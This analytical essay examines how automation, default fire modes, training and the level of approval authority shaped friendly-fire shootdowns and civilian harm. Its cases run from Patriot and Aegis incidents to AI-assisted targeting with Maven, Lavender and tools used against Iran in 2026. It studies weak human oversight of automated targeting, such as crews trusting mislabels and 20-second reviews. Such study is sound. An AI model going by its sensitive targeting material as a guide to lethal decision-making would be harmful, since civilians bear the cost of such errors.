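The computer wrongly classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, rather than just the threat known from Iraq. The aircraft's transponder had also failed, most likely because it lost power, and the crew did not know.

Several people could have prevented the shot. The Patriot crew could have waited, because the system would probably have relabelled the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. Their battalion headquarters had a wider view of the sky, but the crew could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from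 the United States. The planners who set the return route had not accounted for where the Patriots could fire. The Tornado's crew could have followed the procedure for a dead transponder if the cockpit had warned them of the fault.

A person decided to fire, so switching off the automatic mode might not have saved the Tornado. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong label.

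### The F/A-18 and the "second look"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

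In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, but a person would still have had to decide whether to fire. This is the clearest case of a default mode changing the outcome.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's slightly different account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, the higher headquarters did not provide an independent check. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

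In a third incident that spring, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had first tracked the aircraft by mistake. All three deaths occurred in the other two incidents.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But Patriot engaged 11 supposed missiles in total, and two of them (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. That is the error rate that matters to a crew about to fire. The rate per sortie was much lower, at one mistaken engagement for every 20,500, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

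The Board found three main faults. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack better than a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

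### What Hawley found about the crews

Major General Michael Vane, commander at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who then led the laboratory's work on the problem, came to think that no organisation could realistically expect such vigilance. People monitor badly when almost nothing happens, and they need time to work out what is going on when something does.

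Training made this worse. It aimed mainly to certify people for the crew rota, and instructors judged them on whether they carried out set procedures correctly. Hawley calls the result brittle, a word engineers use for software that fails in situations its designers did not foresee. If crew and software are brittle in the same way, the crew is least able to help in the situations where the software fails. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In his experience, officials thought that little more than having someone at the console satisfied the legal requirement for "positive human control".

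Hawley had been predicting this failure since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry both criticised how the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

### What the captain of the Vincennes heard

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, on a route to Dubai that passed over the battle. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing 290 people. Two sources show fairly well what people told the ship's captain, William Rogers. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and *The Fog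 of War* (Cox, 2018) is an account by the Navy's director of history.

He first heard that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The sailor supervising identification had picked up a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because the IFF query stayed fixed on the airfield until an operator moved it by hand. The officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline timetable. The room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones, and the sailor found no matching flight.

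One officer then suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the captain acknowledged the warning but essentially ignored it. Crowe noted that nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending. It was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet by the time Rogers fired. Three other people supported the coordinator, though Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. The Iran Chamber Society describes the coordinator as a junior man who had taken over the lead from a weak superior and was almost shouting. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

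The investigators never fully explained that report. Cox attributes it to a change of track number. Aegis had switched the airliner to a number that another ship was using, and had given the airliner's old number, 4474, to an American jet descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, also judged the aircraft correctly. He pointed his missile radar at it to see whether it would react as a fighter would. It did not, and his own radar showed it climbing steadily. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave the ship a better picture than he had.

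The Vincennes is the usual example of disuse of automation. CSET gives Aegis too much credit when it says the system identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The sensor data were accurate, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The main display did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended looking at adding this. Carlson's silence was also closer to automation bias than to distrust, since he set aside his own correct reading in favour of the Aegis system on the Vincennes.

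CSET's evidence that the Navy taught scepticism about equipment is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. R. Stephen Howard, who wrote it, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, he wrote, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The crew of the Vincennes had applied much the same rule when they first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe thought that Rogers would have had to treat it as hostile even without the F-14 report. Patriot's software also counted a missing IFF reply towards classifying a track as a hostile missile. The two services made similar assumptions about aircraft that did not answer, although they had chosen opposite defaults for who identifies and fires.

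### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake when they shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. This happened hours after their carrier group's first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, but the people on watch that night did not know it was down.

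According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not press a correction hard enough. Under command by negation, the battle watch captain could have forbidden the engagement, but gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, and both missiles had left within about the first minute.

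The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. Crowe found Rogers's decision prudent "given what was in his mind at the time". The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision against all the information available to him, and called it neither responsible nor prudent. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain the following month. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour, and the defence secretary withdrew a letter of censure proposed for one of his officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that this officer had not adequately verified what he told Rogers. A captain who expects to be judged on what he believed at the time has less reason to look for contrary reports.

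### Was one service more centralised?

The shootdowns do not fit a division between a decentralised Aegis, with judgement left to people on the spot, and a centralised Patriot, with headquarters controlling crews through the software. A Patriot battery crew at the bottom of the chain decided to fire on the Tornado, and a battalion headquarters one level up set off the launch that hit the F/A-18. The captains of the two Aegis ships were the most senior people aboard, but admirals had delegated the decision to them, so their authority can be described as centralised within the ship or decentralised within the fleet.

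There is also little sign that a higher decision-maker would have been better informed. Rogers asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less for permission to fire on the gunboats, and Less gave it without knowing that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The false report that the aircraft was diving also travelled up the chain of command, and Crowe at first repeated it to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

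Control was most centralised after the second Patriot shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but it did not fire again at all, and no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the arrangement might have had serious consequences if more had come.

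Default settings, training and crew size separate the two services more clearly than the level of command does. The default mattered most for the F/A-18, and training for the Tornado. The Navy's larger crew was a limited advantage. It gave Rogers one correct suggestion that the aircraft was civilian, but also four people who agreed that it was descending when it was not. The Navy's training was not uniformly better, either. EBSCO reports that many of the crew were not proficient with Aegis, and that one senior officer stuck Post-it notes on the radar screen instead of using the system.

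Command culture in the wider sense may have mattered too. Cox writes that the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because Rogers handled the ship so aggressively, and that film from on board shows the crew cheering and shouting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that in an earlier encounter, Carlson's predecessor on the Sides thought the Vincennes was too close to an Iranian frigate. A team that had heard its captain lobby for a more active role might well have been quicker to take an aircraft for an attacker.

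This comparison rests on a handful of accidents that were investigated because they ended badly. The investigations give no count of the misidentified tracks that crews caught and did not fire on, so nobody can calculate how often crews in either service stopped a mistake. The two services also faced different targets. The Army chose its default partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the default from the effect of the threat. The death tolls are a poor measure of the quality of the decisions because an airliner carries more people than a fighter. To isolate the effect of the default, the Army would have to test similar Patriot crews on the same recorded tracks, with half the crews in each mode.

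### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to query the system to check a classification. By 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened training, and routine postings still moved people out of crews before they became truly proficient. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

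## Strike campaigns in which approval authority moved

After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force moved the decision to fire away from the batteries. Governments have also changed who can approve air strikes. American presidents have tightened and loosened these rules several times since 2013, and the Israeli military loosened them in October 2023. Comparing civilian deaths before and after these changes should help show whether senior or junior officers make safer decisions. But the changes usually came with new rules about whom the forces could attack, and some coincided with the introduction of AI.

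### The 2013 and 2017 strike rules

In May 2013 President Obama issued guidance for strikes on suspected terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities", in practice countries such as Yemen and Somalia. A target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials from several departments reviewed each name, and if they disagreed, the president decided. A strike also required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be injured or killed.

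President Trump loosened these rules in 2017. In March, according to The Intercept (2020), he designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the near-certainty requirement there. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the change also reduced vetting by other departments and let US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations on the continent, attack anyone it judged to be a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, even someone who posed no threat to the United States. General Thomas Waldhauser, AFRICOM's commander, had argued for the change. In October the administration replaced the 2013 guidance. The new version let commanders approve strikes within a plan for each country. It kept near certainty about civilians as a general standard but allowed exceptions.

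Suppose a drone crew found an al-Shabaab recruit guarding a village checkpoint. Under the 2013 rules, they would probably have had to leave him alone because he threatened no Americans. After March 2017, he was a permitted target, and a military commander could approve the strike. Since many more people now qualified as targets, strikes would probably have increased even if the White House had kept approval authority.

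Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. AI did not reach Somalia until nearly the end of that year.

The effect on civilians is harder to establish. In March 2019 AFRICOM said that it had not killed any civilians in more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017. On the same day Amnesty International alleged that five of AFRICOM's strikes had killed 14 civilians and injured eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) reports that Amnesty concluded that looser rules had allowed fatal misidentifications, and that AFRICOM rejected all of Amnesty's findings. Three of the cases in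 Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) occurred between 16 October and 6 December 2017.

The military has since acknowledged some civilian deaths, but far fewer than Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has counted. Its running tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts the toll since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the official figure is five. Experts told The Intercept that the military may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants when targeting standards are relaxed. If so, the official count could stay flat while civilian deaths rose.

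Approval authority moved twice more. In 2021 President Biden required White House permission for most strikes of this kind, and in early 2025 Trump returned the decision to commanders. Common Dreams gives strike totals for Somalia based largely on AFRICOM data: 48 in Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone, 51 in Biden's four years, and 96 in 2025 by the time of writing. Strikes averaged six a year under Obama and about 13 under Biden, so the yearly number was higher both times commanders held authority than when the White House did.

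The pattern reflects presidential policy as much as the level of command that approved strikes. Trump, who delegated the decision, also wanted more strikes. By January 2021 he had withdrawn most American troops from Somalia, which left Biden's commanders with fewer troops there to find targets and fewer to protect. The strike totals also don't measure how carefully anyone checked each target.

The battle for Mosul in Iraq comes closer to a case in which only the level of approval changed. In December 2016 the American command let officers working alongside Iraqi troops approve strikes without going through a headquarters in Baghdad, and it said that the rules of engagement had not changed. The following March an American bomb aimed at two snipers on a roof killed at least 105 civilians sheltering in the building. Military investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted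 by Islamic State, and that neither the Americans nor the Iraqis beside them had known about the civilians. The effect of delegation is still hard to isolate. A general in Baghdad might not have known about the civilians either, and the fighting had meanwhile moved into the crowded western half of the city, where strikes would have been more dangerous at any level of approval.

### Somalia after December 2017

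Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video for people and vehicles. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, explains that the team wanted algorithms in the field by the end of the year and chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause little trouble. Someone on the team also knew a commander there. The software reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, nine months after the rules changed.

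*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars in November 2026, compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The ratios and the deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
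|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

The larger number of strikes explains most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So 35 of the 54 additional deaths would be expected from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike.

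That higher toll may not reflect a real change. If the shares in the bottom row represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than a quarter of the time. With so few deaths, a few very deadly strikes can also shift the average.

The counts also depend on Airwars' method. The group collects and grades local reports of each incident, and its death estimates include only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which it considers the reporting fair. When Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and added ground operations and newly released documents, the estimated toll rose from between 10 and 58 to between 71 and 139. Strikes are also hard to attribute because other countries bomb Somalia. A UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017 described only 14 as US-supported, according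 to Horn Diplomat, while Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States over nearly the same period. None of this biases the comparison in an obvious direction if Airwars graded both periods in the same way and local reporting was equally good in each.

A bigger problem is that the "before" period mixes two sets of rules, since the looser ones were already in force for about nine months of it. A better test of Maven would compare April to November 2017, when commanders had the looser rules but no AI, with 2018 and 2019, when they had both.

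The "after" period may also have involved little AI. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, recounts that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. It examined each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it marked far too many things. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work and helped them adjust the display, for instance by marking a person with a box instead of a blob that might hide a weapon on their shoulder. The analysts gradually started using the software again. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

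Under the other changes, which were in force from the start, lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes and the military used private contractors more extensively. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a veteran of American drone operations said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to clear five "wickets", such as the absence of civilians, and that Africa required fewer. Waldhauser said the looser rules let the military attack targets faster. The Intercept revealed that a Pentagon investigation acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed a woman and her small daughter, but found that the unit had followed standard procedures. If that finding is right, the two could be killed without anyone breaking a rule or trusting a faulty algorithm.

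Looser criteria, delegation and tempo are enough to explain the Somali figures without AI, but AI may still have had an effect. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and he says that other factors contributed to the rise. The software may have prevented some mistakes while the new rules caused many more, in which case the totals would hide its benefit. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia.

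People who worked on Maven argue that better software would save lives. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for hours, mistook his water containers for explosives and killed him and nine other civilians. Maven had no part in that strike, and one member of its team later wrote that the ten would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Nobody can test that claim, but the strike is a reason not to assume that more time or more people watching would have prevented the deaths.

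### Where Maven's part in a strike is known

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told NPR that they had been driving home from work. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

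The software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided that it was a threat. Without the detection, the commander would have had nothing to decide, and the three men would probably have driven past. In this case, AI gave an officer close to the action one more judgement to make, at night and in the middle of a raid, rather than replacing human judgement.

Few such cases are publicly known because the military seldom discloses them. In early 2024 an American official said publicly that computer vision had helped to find targets for that February's strikes in the Middle East, and the military later accepted that one of them had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, as Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* recounts. Yet when reporters asked about individual strikes, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in them, according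 to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Supporters of Maven have told Manson that the system could make officers more accountable because it tags every piece of data. Given the spokesperson's answer, either the tags don't record which detections came from software or nobody had looked them up.

Maven's role grew most in the war in Ukraine, where the United States did not approve the strikes. From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". The corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, an average of one every five and a half minutes. Ukrainian officers decided whether to fire, but they presumably couldn't examine all of the American intelligence behind each location.

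One officer described his work with Maven's detections as a rapid series of "Accept. Accept. Accept." That is weak evidence of carelessness, because accepting a detection is not the same as approving an attack, and he may have been right each time. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 is more informative about the whole process. The people building the system counted six points where a human took part in a decision that could lead to an attack. With Maven, computers took over at three of them and the human became a supervisor at one, but a commander still made the final decision.

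### Gaza from October 2023

On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a much wider range of targets in Gaza. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the order let these officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier conflicts, the limit for most strikes had been far lower. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack but said that its forces had followed the law.

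The Israeli military was also using AI on a new scale. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Another, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli magazine *+972* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The military rejected central parts of his account.

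| | Officers interviewed by *+972* | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| Review by a person | About 20 seconds for a suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | An analyst must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition |
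| Errors | About 10 per cent, known from a sample check | Systems are tools for analysts and do not predict whether someone is a terrorist |
| Civilian harm | Limits set in advance, often 15 or 20 for a junior militant | An individual assessment before each strike |

The two accounts of review could both be true. The military described what its procedures require, and the officers described what they said people did under pressure. An army can require independent verification even if the people on a shift spend 20 seconds on it. To establish how targets were reviewed in practice, someone outside the chain of command would need the system's records of when each file was opened and approved.

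If the officers are right, the check could not have stopped most errors. They said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. Nearly all of these would be men, so confirming that the target was male would not have ruled them out. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, compared with 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. But the officers were anonymous, they may have served in only some of the units involved, and their 10 per cent figure covers people the software marked, not people the air force attacked. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also notes that only some of the automated tools the organisation has documented in Gaza use AI.

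The 11-day war between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 offers a partial comparison. The Israeli military already had the Gospel, and about 250 Palestinians died. Gaza's health ministry reported more than 3,000 deaths in the first 11 days of the war that began in October 2023. AI was present in both wars, so its presence alone does not explain the difference. The wider powers were new in 2023, but so were Lavender's expanded role, the aim of destroying Hamas and the anger that followed the October attack.

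Another reason nobody can say how much of the destruction came from AI and how much from delegation is that a force can strike only the targets it has both found and approved. If analysts find 25 targets a day and senior officers have time to approve 20, the force makes 20 strikes. Software that raises the number of targets found to 100 adds no strikes, because the senior officers still approve only 20. Delegation that raises the number of possible approvals to 150 adds only five, because the analysts still find only 25. Both changes together allow 100 strikes a day, which is 80 more than before, and there is no correct way to divide those 80 between the software and the delegation. A force that has made one of these changes also has a strong incentive to make the other.

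### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, and Manson reports that these included the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's model Claude. She cautions that AI may not be the reason so many targets were struck. By early April the total had passed 12,000, or roughly 300 a day. The first day's count was more than three times that average, as one would expect if planners had prepared the opening list beforehand, which air staffs did long before they had such software.

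On that first day a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that the building had been part of the base until a wall separated them, sometime between 2013 and 2016. If the Pentagon's preliminary finding is right, the record was at least ten years out of date.

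People make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had misplaced another building on their maps, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. At Minab, AI might have copied the old label into a target file, ranked the file highly or left too little time to check it, or it might have played no part. Just Security noted that it was not yet clear how much AI had contributed.

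Official statements have not settled the question. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions", KTVZ reported. His statement is compatible with every possibility just listed, since an officer who approves a file with a wrong label has made the decision. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

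Amodei's ignorance is plausible, because Manson found that no supplier can see everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon in February over safeguards in its contract, and that the Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk. The company's two red lines were fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and a list of targets that an officer approves crosses neither.

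Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Of these explanations, ignored warnings would matter most to the question of command. If someone did notice the school and their objection was ignored, better software or another analyst would not have helped. The staff would have met the first part of the stop rate, which is noticing, but not the second.

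Minab is also poor evidence against delegation. A higher headquarters normally plans Tomahawk missions, so the mistake probably passed through a senior staff with lawyers and no-strike lists without anyone stopping it. Without the Pentagon's report, it is impossible to say who approved the target, how long they had or what was on their screen.

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would require a report within 60 days on the use of AI in strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June.

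Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This appears to be the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon or an AI company. Abraham's article on Lavender was entered into the record. The witnesses could explain why human approval might not provide real control, but none was in a position to say what had happened at Minab.

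Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its legally required programme for reducing civilian harm. If American strikes in 2026 prove to have killed more civilians per target than those in earlier wars, the loss of the programme's specialists, rather than AI, could explain the increase.

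### When every strike is lawful

These cases are mostly about mistakes. Shereshevsky's worry about the sheer number of targets, which he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, applies even if officers make no mistakes.

The laws of war forbid some attacks and permit others, but they never require a force to attack. Armies have held back for moral or tactical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process enough targets. Shereshevsky and Shany call this the principle of restraint. Decision-support software removes the limit on finding and processing targets. At the rates in Shereshevsky's illustration, software would find 18,250 lawful targets a year instead of a hundred. An army's capacity to attack would then come close to the most that the law allows.

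The law sets no obvious limit on the total number of civilians killed in a campaign, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. Suppose each strike hits a depot important enough to make two expected civilian deaths lawful. The expected toll would be 200 civilians after 100 strikes and 36,500 after 18,250, and a lawyer reviewing the files one by one could approve every strike in either case.

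The law arguably does limit harm to civilians, if officers apply it honestly. An army usually attacks the most valuable targets first, so as the software works down the list, each further target offers less military advantage and justifies less civilian harm. By the ten-thousandth target, two civilian deaths might well be excessive. But the limit only tightens in this way if someone weighs the value of each target afresh. A standing limit, such as the 20 civilians per strike in the Israeli order, lets an officer skip that judgement.

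Shereshevsky does not settle whether, in a war of deep hostility, an army without such software would destroy much less or would still use all the capacity it had. Somalia slightly supports the second possibility, since strikes there rose steeply in 2017, before any algorithm was in use. Software also cannot supply bombs or aircraft, which may run short before targets do.

Shereshevsky and Shany discuss, as one remedy, tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support software. The law could presume such strikes illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

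A threshold would combine the two kinds of command, with a senior authority setting the limit and junior officers choosing targets within it. If officers still had to justify each strike below the limit, the threshold would add protection. But if they came to treat it as an allowance, as the officers who spoke to *+972* described, it would make approval faster and easier to delegate, and the number of strikes could increase.

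## The People's Liberation Army: party control and AI in command

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state, and party committees within the chain of command share in most important decisions. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so outsiders have to rely on regulations, official newspapers, procurement tenders and exercises to judge how its officers might use AI.

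### Who makes a decision

The highest military body is the Central Military Commission. Formally there are two commissions, one for the party and one for the state, but they normally have the same members. Since 2017 the commission has had seven seats: a chairman, two vice-chairmen and four others, including the head of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Under the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman, Xi Jinping, has the final say and the others advise him.

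Below the commission, the rules call for collective decisions. Yuhan Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, describes the system in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026). Each unit from the regiment upward has a party committee, and a standing committee of five or six leading members runs the unit from day to day. The standing committee decides all "major issues", including military affairs, personnel and logistics. The military commander and the political commissar, an officer responsible for party policy, discipline and morale, are equals. The commissar usually serves as the committee's secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. Once the committee has decided, the commander carries out the military work and the commissar the political work. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army command, major decisions require the commander and the commissar to agree.

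In an emergency, the commander may decide alone but must report to the committee afterwards. According to one of the theses summarised in *PLA Organization and Command Culture*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), the commander must also justify such decisions, and the committee remains the main source of plans and decisions even during combat.

Suppose a PLA brigade were fighting in the river town. In the morning its standing committee might decide to keep the drones from the crossing and set which kinds of buildings the brigade may bomb. The commander and staff would then choose targets. If soldiers began loading the drones at dusk, the commander could order the strike alone and explain it to the committee the next day. A real brigade might work differently, and the PLA does not publish its rules of engagement or say who may approve which targets.

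From 2015 Xi reorganised much of the PLA and created five theatre commands, each responsible for operations in one region. Lim (2024), a University of Tokyo working paper by a different author from the Singaporean major, finds that these reforms left the party committees and commissars largely unchanged.

### A check on the strike or on loyalty?

The party created commissars, as the Soviet leadership had done, to keep the army obedient. A commissar therefore has more reason to ask whether a strike follows party policy than whether the software has misidentified the target.

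A commissar may have political reasons to protect civilians. Killing forty furniture makers in a town that the party hopes to govern would damage its cause, and the commissar might be the person to point this out. In *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film co-produced by the Chinese navy, a ship's captain must decide whether to wait for marines who are out of contact or move evacuated civilians further out to sea. The commissar takes him aside, stresses the political importance of keeping the civilians safe, and leaves the decision to him. Yuhan Lim suggests that this is how the PLA would like captains and commissars to work together, but the film is poor evidence of how they do so in practice.

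Commissars know enough about fighting that they could, in principle, spot a bad target. Many began as junior officers on the command track, and naval commissars now have to pass examinations in naval operations. When Chinese and Vietnamese forces clashed at Johnson South Reef in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the fight.

Whether a second signature stops more mistakes also depends on how it affects the first signatory. Nobody outside the PLA has the real figures, but suppose, for illustration, that a commander alone would stop 30 per cent of the software's wrong recommendations and that a commissar would independently stop 10 per cent. Together they would stop 37 per cent. But the commissar also gives the commander's superior an opinion of the commander's performance. If this makes the commander more reluctant to refuse strikes that the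 superior wants, and the commander therefore stops only 22 per cent, the two together stop about 30 per cent, the same as the commander would have stopped alone.

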